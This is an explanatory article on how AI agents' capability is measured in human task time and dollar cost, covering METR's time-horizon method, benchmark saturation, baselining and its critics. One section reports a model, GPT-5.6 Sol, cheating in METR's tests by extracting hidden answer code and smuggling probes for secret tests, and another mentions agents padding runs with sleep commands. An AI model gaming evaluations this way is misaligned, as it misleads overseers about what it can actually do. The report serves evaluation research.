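# Measuring AI capability in human time and dollar cost

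## What is being measured: human time, machine time and money

People who test AI systems now often report the results in hours and dollars. A figure in hours usually gives the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for them. A figure in dollars gives the cost of having the system do a piece of work, sometimes alongside the cost of having a person do it. Most of these systems are agents, which are AI models joined to software that lets them use tools and take many steps towards a goal. Both kinds of figure became more common because percentage scores on fixed tests, the older way of reporting capability, had stopped working well for strong models.

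### Why percentage scores stopped being informative

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard way of marking the answers. MMLU, one of the best known, is a multiple-choice test on subjects from astronomy to international law, and guessing scores 25%. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Leading models score so close to that limit that the differences between them may be noise, and AI companies no longer report MMLU scores.

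When models get close to the maximum score on a test, harder tests replace it, and scores on those start to climb too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions from early 2025, the best model scored 13.4% when the test was released. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 53%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. On FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, scores rose during 2025 from 2.0% (24% after the release of OpenAI's o3) to 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

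A test in MMLU's condition is usually called "saturated". *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to distinguish reliably and are near the highest the test seems to allow. If the scores bunch together well below that ceiling, the paper calls it stagnation, which a better model may end. The paper measures the bunching on 60 language benchmarks with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's statistical error. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with its error, and an index near 0 means the best model is clearly ahead of the fifth-best. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or above, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

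That count is uncertain because it depends on how the index treats the number of questions in a test. On a hypothetical benchmark of 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%. Akhtar and colleagues compute the error as if a test had only the square root of its real number of questions, here 100, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. The error of the gap is then about 4 percentage points, R is about 0.5 and the index is 0.78, which is high saturation. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the error falls to 0.4 points, R rises to about 4.9 and the index drops to practically zero. When they used full question counts on their real data, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish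 saturation from stagnation. It still seems safe to conclude that many popular tests no longer rank the leading models.

Even when a test is far from saturated, a score on it means little outside that test. A score of 60% is a share of one particular set of questions, and the people who assembled the set decided how hard it would be. Sometimes they kept only questions that the models of the day got wrong, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and then the early scores reflect the filter as much as the models. One model can therefore score quite differently on tests of what sounds like the same skill. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on another, FrontierSWE v2, according to Anthropic figures in Hardwareluxx's *Claude Fable und Mythos 5.2*. A reader cannot work out from these numbers how a model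 with 60% on one test would do on the other. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* opens with the complaint that each time a harder test replaces a saturated one, the old line on the chart ends, so no long-term trend can be drawn.

### Human time as a common scale

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed placing every task on one scale according to how long it takes a person. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, timed skilled people on most of them, and had 13 models attempt the same tasks.

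The tasks vary widely in how long they take people. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and repairing the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a trading program by writing custom code for a graphics processor takes eight hours.

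METR uses each agent's pattern of successes and failures to calculate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Lee cites time horizons of about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about three hours for GPT-5, from 2025. It would be hard to measure both models with an ordinary percentage test, because GPT-5 would get nearly full marks on questions easy enough for GPT-2 to get some right.

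Measuring tasks in human time makes results from different tests comparable, but tests can still saturate. A task suite (the fixed set of tasks used for a measurement) always has a longest task, so if an agent solves nearly all the tasks, the evaluator can't put an upper bound on its ability. The scale also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which needs separate evidence.

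### Tasks, agents, runs and tokens

For its own evaluations, Anthropic defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with METR's current measurements, adds that a task must be a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. METR thinks of a long task as more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

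An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies the tools and manages the loop of steps. The scaffold can greatly affect how many tasks the agent solves. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, a suite of 39 tasks in which the agent must rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and report the correct result. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its medium reasoning setting, solved 37 tasks (94.9%) in the Codex CLI scaffold and 20 (51.3%) in the CORE-Agent scaffold. A time horizon or cost figure also describes the model and scaffold together, even when a headline mentions only the model.

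A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Results vary between runs, so evaluators do several. METR does six runs per task, and each run has a time limit and a token limit.

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge for them. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read (input) and $40 per million tokens written (output), so reading one web page costs two cents. The inference cost of a run is the total of these charges. An agent works in many steps, and each step may send the model the earlier conversation again, so the input can grow large. Caching, a steep discount on text that the model has recently processed, reduces the cost of this repeated input.

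### One job, four numbers

Suppose a shop owner wants a program that merges customer records from two old databases. A skilled programmer would need two hours to write it. An agent writes it in ten minutes and uses $4 of tokens. The owner pays $300 for the finished program.

The two hours are the human time. They depend on the task and the people who do such tasks, and would be the same if no agent existed. This number determines the job's place on METR's scale.

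The ten minutes are the agent's running time. In METR's experience, when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. METR does not publish exact running times because they depend heavily on the setup and on which company serves the model.

The $4 is the inference cost. At the list prices of Fable 5.2, it would buy 250,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, with no caching. A longer run does not necessarily cost more. Anthropic sells a fast mode that produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second at double the price, so the owner's job might cost $8 and take five minutes. In Anthropic's worked example, a one-hour coding session with the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 costs 58 cents. The price per token does not determine the cost of a task either. Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task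 than Opus 4.6 at identical token rates, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*. Among the CORE-Bench agents, Nadgir and colleagues found two with the same 97.4% accuracy, one of which cost roughly 60% less than the other. The $4 also covers only one run, whether or not the resulting program works.

The $300 is the price of the finished work, and it doesn't necessarily rise or fall with any of the other three. Lee reports that METR pays the programmers it times at least $50 an hour. At $50 an hour, two hours of labour would cost $100. A hospital with the same two-hour problem in its billing system might be willing to pay ten times the shop owner's fee.

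There is some evidence that a job's price does not predict how difficult it is for AI. In a 2026 METR note on the limits of the time-horizon method, Thomas Kwa cites OpenAI's finding that prices on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs with real prices, did not correlate with how often a model succeeded. Kwa would have expected price to be a decent proxy for engineers' hours, and has no explanation for the result. Prices may track hours poorly, or hours may be a poor predictor of success on jobs of that kind. In either case, a time horizon can't be inferred from a job's price.

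From these four numbers, a company could truthfully claim that in the same run its agent was 12 times faster than a programmer (ten minutes against two hours), was 25 times cheaper ($4 against $100 of wages), or turned $4 into $300, a factor of 75. None of these figures is a time horizon, which requires many tasks of different lengths and a count of how often the agent succeeds.

### What a two-hour time horizon does not mean

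A two-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person. Many readers think it means that the agent can work unattended for two hours, a reading METR explicitly rejects on its own page. Kwa describes the horizon in the METR note as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a person two hours, and it may well finish such a task, correctly or not, in ten minutes.

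*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested a separate ability, working for a set length of time. Agents received 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, each at three requested durations, with an instruction to keep working for the full period. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in only 4% of its runs. When the three agents in the main experiments could choose when to stop, their median running times were 6 to 13 minutes.

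A run that lasts about as long as requested may still contain little extra work. Of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, 14 ended with the agent issuing a sleep command after it appeared to have finished. The longest duration requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, yet nearly two thirds of the tasks received the same score at both. The study used only one wording of the instruction and one run per duration, so the exact percentages might change with other wordings or more runs, but a gap as wide as 63% to 4% probably would not disappear.

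The same confusion can make an agent look more capable than measurements have shown. Anthropic had Fable 5.2 coordinate more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. If every agent had run throughout, they would have used about 192,000 hours of machine time. Neither the eight days nor the 192,000 hours is a time horizon. To place the project on METR's scale, someone would first have to establish how long a skilled person would need for it and how much of the work could have been divided among many people working at once.

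## How long a task takes a person

To calculate a time horizon, METR needs to know how long each task in the suite takes a person. It finds most of these times by baselining, which means paying skilled people ("baseliners") to attempt the tasks and timing them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a retitled version of the paper that introduced the time horizon.

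### How METR times people

The baseliners work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, puts baseliners' pay at $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour. Everyone who completes a task gets a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person also gets their full hourly rate multiplied by the same average. If the average was four hours, a baseliner on $80 an hour would get $160 for succeeding and another $320 for being the fastest.

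Kwa and colleagues used just over 800 human attempts at tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total. Of these, 249 were on 66 tasks that take seconds, and 236 succeeded. The other 558 were on longer tasks from two collections, HCAST (software tasks of one minute to 30 hours) and RE-Bench (seven research problems in machine learning), and 286 succeeded. About 82 of the longer tasks had human attempts, with an average of seven attempts per task, of which three or four succeeded.

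METR rates all seven RE-Bench problems at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours, so the eight-hour rating is not a measurement in the same sense as the other task times.

The paper relies on researchers' estimates of the human time for 21 of the 169 tasks it counts. All 21 are from HCAST. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, David Rein of METR describes a task that is probably one of them. The task is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for computing digital fingerprints of files. He thinks that METR never got a human time for it.

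The 21 tasks with estimated times are only 12% of the suite, but estimates are much more common among the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The November 2026 update added tasks with far longer estimated times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon of many hours therefore probably depends largely on estimated human times.

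### Averaging the times

When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. If three people take one, two and four hours, the product is 8, so the geometric mean is two hours. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 2 hours 20 minutes.

The two means differ more when one person is very slow. If the slowest baseliner needs 16 hours instead of four, the arithmetic mean rises to 6 hours 20 minutes, but the geometric mean rises only to 3 hours 10 minutes. Rein explains that METR did not want people who take far longer than others to dominate the result. Thomas Kwa, in his METR note on the method's limits, estimates that using arithmetic means would raise the human times by about 25%.

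A change of that kind would make every agent look more capable, but it would not make progress look faster. METR's fitted curve uses the logarithm of human time, so raising every task's time by 25% raises every horizon by 25%. A two-hour horizon becomes two and a half hours, and a four-hour horizon becomes five, which is still twice as long. The doubling time, the calendar time in which the leading horizon doubles, therefore stays the same. It changes only if the percentage error differs between long and short tasks.

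### One task has several human times

To time its tasks, METR looks for people with a reasonable amount of relevant expertise rather than average members of the public. Rein argues that a person picked at random would not be doing these tasks in real life, so their times would reveal little about the work an AI could take over.

That choice means the scale doesn't measure how rare a skill is. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, compared multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Each might take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, although far fewer people can do the second. Rein considers this useful, because many tests already measure whether AI can answer questions that few people can, and METR wants to measure something closer to the number of steps in a piece of work. A long time horizon is therefore poor evidence that a model has rare expertise,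 which a model with a short time horizon may still have.

The times also depend on how well a person knows the project. METR's baseliners have not worked on the code before or talked to the people who wrote it, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the project would usually be faster.

Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a small set of real issues from METR's own code. At those ratios, a repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes would take a contractor between 1 hour 40 minutes and 6 hours, and either one's time is a correct human time for the repair. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the ratios held generally, an agent with a two-hour horizon on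 METR's scale would have a horizon of only 7 to 24 minutes in maintainers' time.

The ratio of a newcomer's time to a maintainer's probably shrinks as tasks get longer, because a newcomer has to learn a project only once. If learning it takes three hours, a 20-minute repair takes the newcomer ten times as long as the maintainer, but a 40-hour project takes only 8% longer. Multiplying a long horizon by the ratios from METR's small repairs would therefore be a mistake.

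The measured rate of progress can depend on who sets the human times. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source software, annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had already had a few hours to get to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took longer than these estimates, especially on the easiest tasks. The low estimates make weak models' time horizons too short and the later growth too steep. Time horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The annotators' estimates may explain part of that difference.

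### What counts as one task

METR's rule that a task can't be trivially split excludes both a batch of separate mathematics problems and a search for a few facts hidden in ten million words of text. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 667 hours to read the text, but 667 people could read it in about an hour, so the time from start to finish depends on the number of readers.

If METR counted a batch of separate problems as one long task, the result would depend mostly on the pass mark. Suppose an agent solves 90% of one-hour problems, and an evaluator labels a batch of a thousand as a 1,000-hour task. If the pass mark is 850 correct answers, the agent will almost certainly pass and seem able to do 1,000-hour tasks. But if it must solve every problem, its chance of passing is 0.9^1000, which is practically zero. The agent's ability is the same either way, and neither result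 shows whether it can do work in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

Adding people does little to shorten a job like debugging, because whoever takes the next step needs to know what has already failed. Kwa's definition of the horizon therefore refers to serial labour, which is work that has to happen in sequence.

The definition gets harder to apply as projects get longer. Kwa points out that the tasks in METR's suite are all self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve several people. If six programmers spend a year on a product, only some of their work has to happen in sequence, so there is no obvious way to express the project's length as one number. Kwa also asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon would get the manager feedback a person would get over three years. Kwa thinks the question has no right answer yet, because none of METR's tasks involves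 back-and-forth with a human.

### Few baseliners, mostly from one network

Witkin mainly objects that the human times come from too few people, and from the wrong ones. The HCAST team recruited primarily through METR employees' professional network. Its 140 baseliners made 563 attempts, or about four each. Witkin estimates that METR's paper had times from around three successful attempts per task, many of them by the same people, and argues that nobody can generalise from such a sample to all software engineers, let alone all humans.

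In their abstract, Kwa and colleagues define the time horizon by the time that "humans typically take", which is broader than their sample can support. In their conclusion, they more carefully describe a horizon as relative to the skill and context of the baseliners, the people timed on the tasks. Kwa has since written that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than METR's baseliners.

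If typical professionals need one and a half times as long as METR's baseliners on every task, every horizon METR reports should also be one and a half times as long, but the doubling time is still correct. Random error from timing only a few people per task also seems to have little effect on the trend. Kwa and colleagues tested this by multiplying each task's time by a random factor, drawn from the spread they had seen among baseliners, and repeating the analysis 10,000 times, and Kwa describes the impact as minimal.

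Some defenders of METR reply that other benchmarks show similar growth. One counterargument on Transformer, which also published Witkin's article, is that annotators guessed many of the human times for those benchmarks. This objection seems fair, because agreement with guesses is weak evidence that METR's times are accurate.

Witkin also objects that hourly pay rewards people for working slowly. The bonuses at least partly offset this. In the $80 example, an extra hour earns $80, but losing first place costs $320. Someone who sees no chance of being fastest would still gain from taking longer, and the published terms do not show how often that happened.

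### The attempts that METR leaves out

Nearly half of the attempts on the longer tasks failed, and METR leaves these failures out when it calculates human times. Kwa justifies this by saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Still, if a skilled person works for six hours without finishing, the task would take them more than six hours. Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends before some patients have recovered, and they use survival analysis to count each unfinished case as a minimum time. Rein thinks METR would need more attempts per task to do this well.

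Suppose three people finish a task in two, three and four hours, and two others give up after six. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.9 hours. Counting the two who gave up as if they had finished at six hours raises the geometric mean to 3.9 hours. The true figure is higher, because they would have needed more than six hours to finish.

The omission may matter most for long tasks. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, baseliners were allowed, and had some incentive, to drop tasks when they were making no progress, and most had to stop at about eight hours. On a task that typically takes ten hours, only unusually fast people would finish in time, and METR would record only their times.

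*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the baseliners' failures to compare people and models directly. It defines a different horizon, the longest task length at which a model still succeeds more often than the baseliners do. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The faster figure depends on treating a failed attempt as evidence that the person could not do the task. If many baseliners gave up because they could earn more by moving on, the measured success rate understates human ability, and models appear to overtake people earlier than they really do.

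### How far these errors move the results

In a November 2026 LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. The new analysis accounted for the small number of attempts, the failures, and the tasks that no baseliner completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Accounting for failed attempts changed the horizons themselves more, raising them by 28 to 47%. A two-hour horizon would become roughly 2 hours 35 minutes to 2 hours 55 minutes. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

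ErnestScribbler also considered what would happen if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another. Horizons would then change by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a published horizon of two hours could mean 52 minutes or 4 hours 36 minutes. This gives a rough size for Witkin's objection, because people recruited from one network could well be faster or slower as a group than other professionals. METR's confidence intervals reflect the choice of tasks and the variation between runs, and do not cover such an error.

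Stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Suppose the leading horizon grows from one hour to eight hours in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the eight-hour horizon would be 16 hours at the slower group's pace. That would be four doublings, or one every three months, so METR would have understated the speed of progress. Overestimating the length of long tasks that nobody timed would have the opposite effect.

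Kwa argues that even errors like these would barely affect the long-run trend, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings. A twofold error in the longest task times would change the total by one doubling, or about 8%. The argument is much weaker for a short period. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no baselines. METR's human times are good enough to estimate a doubling time over several years, but showing that progress sped up in a particular year requires better times for long tasks.

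### Predicting human time from AI results

Since baselining is slow and expensive, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proposed a way to predict human times from how AI models perform. Their method comes from educational testing, where item response theory estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the students are AI models. The probability that a model solves a task is

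P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance.

The difficulty b has no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues used METR's tasks to convert it into time. They plotted the logarithm of each task's human time against its difficulty for models and fitted a straight line. The line accounted for 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. If a task on the line takes a person 30 minutes, the predicted time for a task two units harder is 30 × 2.26 × 2.26, or about 153 minutes, even if no one has timed a person on it. The same line converts a model's ability into a time horizon. They found that this horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's original figure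 of seven.

It would be circular to use these predictions to show that models fail on tasks because the tasks are long. BRIDGE assigns a long human time to any task on which models do badly, even one a person could finish in five minutes. METR's measured times avoid this problem because they come from people and don't depend on how any model did.

Liu and colleagues' doubling time is not fully independent of METR's trend, though they describe it as independent validation. They use METR's human times to convert to hours, so if those times are all half what they should be, the predictions are too. They also justify the straight line partly by METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially.

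The method is only partly circular, however. The straight line would have fitted badly if human time had no relation to what models find hard. Liu and colleagues also compared their predictions with human times from outside METR, on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and report that the two align well. On Cybench they left out every task that no model had solved, so the comparison does not cover the hardest tasks.

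Even a close overall fit can leave large errors on single tasks when the tasks range from seconds to hours. If human times typically differ from their average by a factor of 20, a line that accounts for 81% of the variation would still typically miss a task's time by a factor of 3.7. Such predictions could help place a whole benchmark on METR's scale, because errors on individual tasks partly cancel, but anyone who needs the human time for a particular task would still have to time people on it.

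## How the time horizon is calculated

Once METR has a human time for each task, it runs an agent on the suite, records which runs succeed, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Several decisions made before the curve is fitted can change the result.

### Running the agent

METR starts with a small set of development tasks, separate from the test tasks. It uses them to choose a scaffold for the model and to fix faults that cause spurious failures. Candidate scaffolds include ReAct and Triframe, as well as the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. If METR tuned the scaffold on the test tasks, the agent's score could rise without the agent getting better at other work.

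For the original measurements, Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks on tuning for each of two models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the other models the same scaffold with at most minor changes. They regard their results as a reasonable lower bound because some models might have done better with more tuning.

METR then runs the model six times on every task in the main set, or about 1,000 runs in all (the original paper used about eight per task). METR says these should take about a day, but the infrastructure often breaks or a task needs fixing, so an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. When the runs finish, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, because running out of tokens halfway through a task is poor evidence that the model couldn't have finished it.

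METR also checks for cheating. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, which several people then review to decide whether to change the scores.

METR counts each run as either a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, it sets a pass mark that represents human performance. If the pass mark is 0.8 and an agent scores 0.75 in all six runs, METR records six failures, the same as for an agent that did nothing. Kwa and colleagues note that this mostly affects the hardest tasks, where partial progress is common.

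### How cheating changes the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three time horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ only in how they treat cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with its ReAct scaffold.

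METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave a horizon of more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite. When METR excluded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours.

Suppose an agent honestly solves a task in two runs, fails in two and cheats in the other two. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR discards the cheating runs.

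Counting cheating as failure underrates an agent that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several long tasks that were especially informative.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead based its conclusion that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The 11.3-hour figure still measures how often Sol solved the tasks legitimately in this setup. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different horizon.

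### The formula

Many of METR's tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as making a three-by-three crossword and a five-by-five one. An agent that can do one can often do the others, so a large family could dominate the result. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of nine, each task has a weight of one third, and the whole family counts three times as much as a task that is alone in its family. The current suite has 228 tasks in 79 families, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

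METR then fits this formula to each agent's successes and failures:

log-odds of success = a − b · log2(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An agent with an 80% chance of success has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39. At 50%, the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are zero.

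The number a is the agent's log-odds on a one-minute task. The number b is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles, so a large b means success drops quickly as tasks get longer. METR uses logistic regression to find the values of a and b that best fit the agent's results. In this formula, each doubling of human time has the same effect, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight, although Nguyen and Fithian find that a curved relationship fits better.

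The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the log-odds are zero, which is 2^(a/b). The 80% horizon is the value at which the log-odds are ln 4, which is the 50% horizon multiplied by 2^(−ln 4 / b).

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a b of 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than 120 minutes, so the log-odds of success are −1.2 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 / 0.6 is about 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 halvings below 120 minutes, or about 24 minutes. The same calculation for 99%, where the odds are 99 to 1, gives a horizon of about 36 seconds.

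| Human time (illustrative agent) | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 4.6 | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 1.4 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

An agent can complete some tasks longer than its time horizon. The agent in the table, for example, should still solve nearly a quarter of eight-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, could complete some tasks that took people more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* incorrectly introduces the horizon as the longest task an agent can complete, but then sets out the correct method.

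### What 50% means across tasks

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent has an even chance on every task of a certain length, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the other half. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it predicts only the average success rate across tasks that take humans the same amount of time.

METR's results for GPT-5 lie between these extremes. METR puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, while Lee cites three hours. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and succeeded in only some runs on the rest.

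GPT-5 had the same result in all six runs on about two thirds of the tasks. If each run had been a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result every time, because the chance of six successes would be 1 in 64, and so would the chance of six failures.

This matters to anyone who plans to run an agent repeatedly and keep the best result. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving every task, at least one of six attempts would succeed 98% of the time. But GPT-5 would solve only about two thirds of the tasks even with six attempts at each, because it never solved the rest. A user also can't tell from the horizon whether the agent always or never solves a particular two-hour job.

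### Why METR does not publish a 99% horizon

The formula gives a 99% horizon for any agent, but that horizon depends heavily on b. If the invented agent had a b of 0.4 instead of 0.6, its 50% horizon could still be 120 minutes, but its 99% horizon would fall from 36 seconds to 2.5 seconds. With a b of 0.8, its 99% horizon would be about 2 minutes 14 seconds. The 80% horizon would change proportionally much less, from 11 minutes with a b of 0.4 to 36 minutes with a b of 0.8.

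To measure a 99% horizon directly, METR would need many tasks on which the agent almost never fails. In 100 runs, an agent with a 99% success rate fails once on average and one with a 97% rate fails three times, a difference that chance could easily hide. The tasks would also have to be very short, which METR says makes them harder to design and to time people on.

Faulty tasks would also cause more trouble at higher success thresholds. If one task in 50 rejects correct answers, even a perfect agent scores only 98%. This barely affects a 50% horizon, but it would make a 99% horizon impossible to reach.

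METR's existing tasks of under a minute also differ from its longer ones in that they consist of single steps, whereas the longer ones require an agent to work with tools. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates jump at the boundary between the two groups. An implied 99% horizon of 36 seconds is close to that boundary, where the fitted curve is unreliable.

### Is 50% too low?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. He wrote it in May 2026, after METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview had caused alarm on social media. Marcus considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI, and a graph of 50% horizons doesn't address it. He adds that nobody has data for success rates of 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether progress at those rates will follow the same curve. A year earlier, his *The latest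 AI scaling graph* had praised the care that went into METR's tasks but called the graph's premise flawed.

METR replies that the trends for the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, and that it expects the same at higher reliability. In the original paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Witkin, who rejects the METR graph on other grounds, accepts that the rates of improvement are similar but points out that the 80% horizons are much shorter.

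That is a good answer to the claim that reliability isn't improving, but it doesn't show that current agents are reliable. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. With a doubling time of seven months, agents would reach a given task length at 80% reliability about 16 months after they reached it at 50%. For the invented agent, whose b is 0.6, the delay between reaching 50% and 99% reliability would be nearly four and a half years. A shorter doubling time would reduce both delays proportionally.

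Individual models can also depart from the shared trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released earlier in 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Between these two models, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold but the 80% horizon grew less than twofold, so anyone who needed 80% reliability would have seen much less progress.

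Some of that gap may be noise. METR estimates b separately for each agent, and the pairs of horizons imply a b of about 0.4 for Opus 4.5 and 0.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nguyen and Fithian compared this approach with using one b for all agents, which a METR research note had tried first. Using a single b predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures, so at least some of the variation in b between agents is probably random.

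If b were the same for all agents, the 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two would grow at the same rate. METR's expectation about 99% would also follow, but only if the formula still held that far from the middle of the curve. Marcus is right that nobody has measured this.

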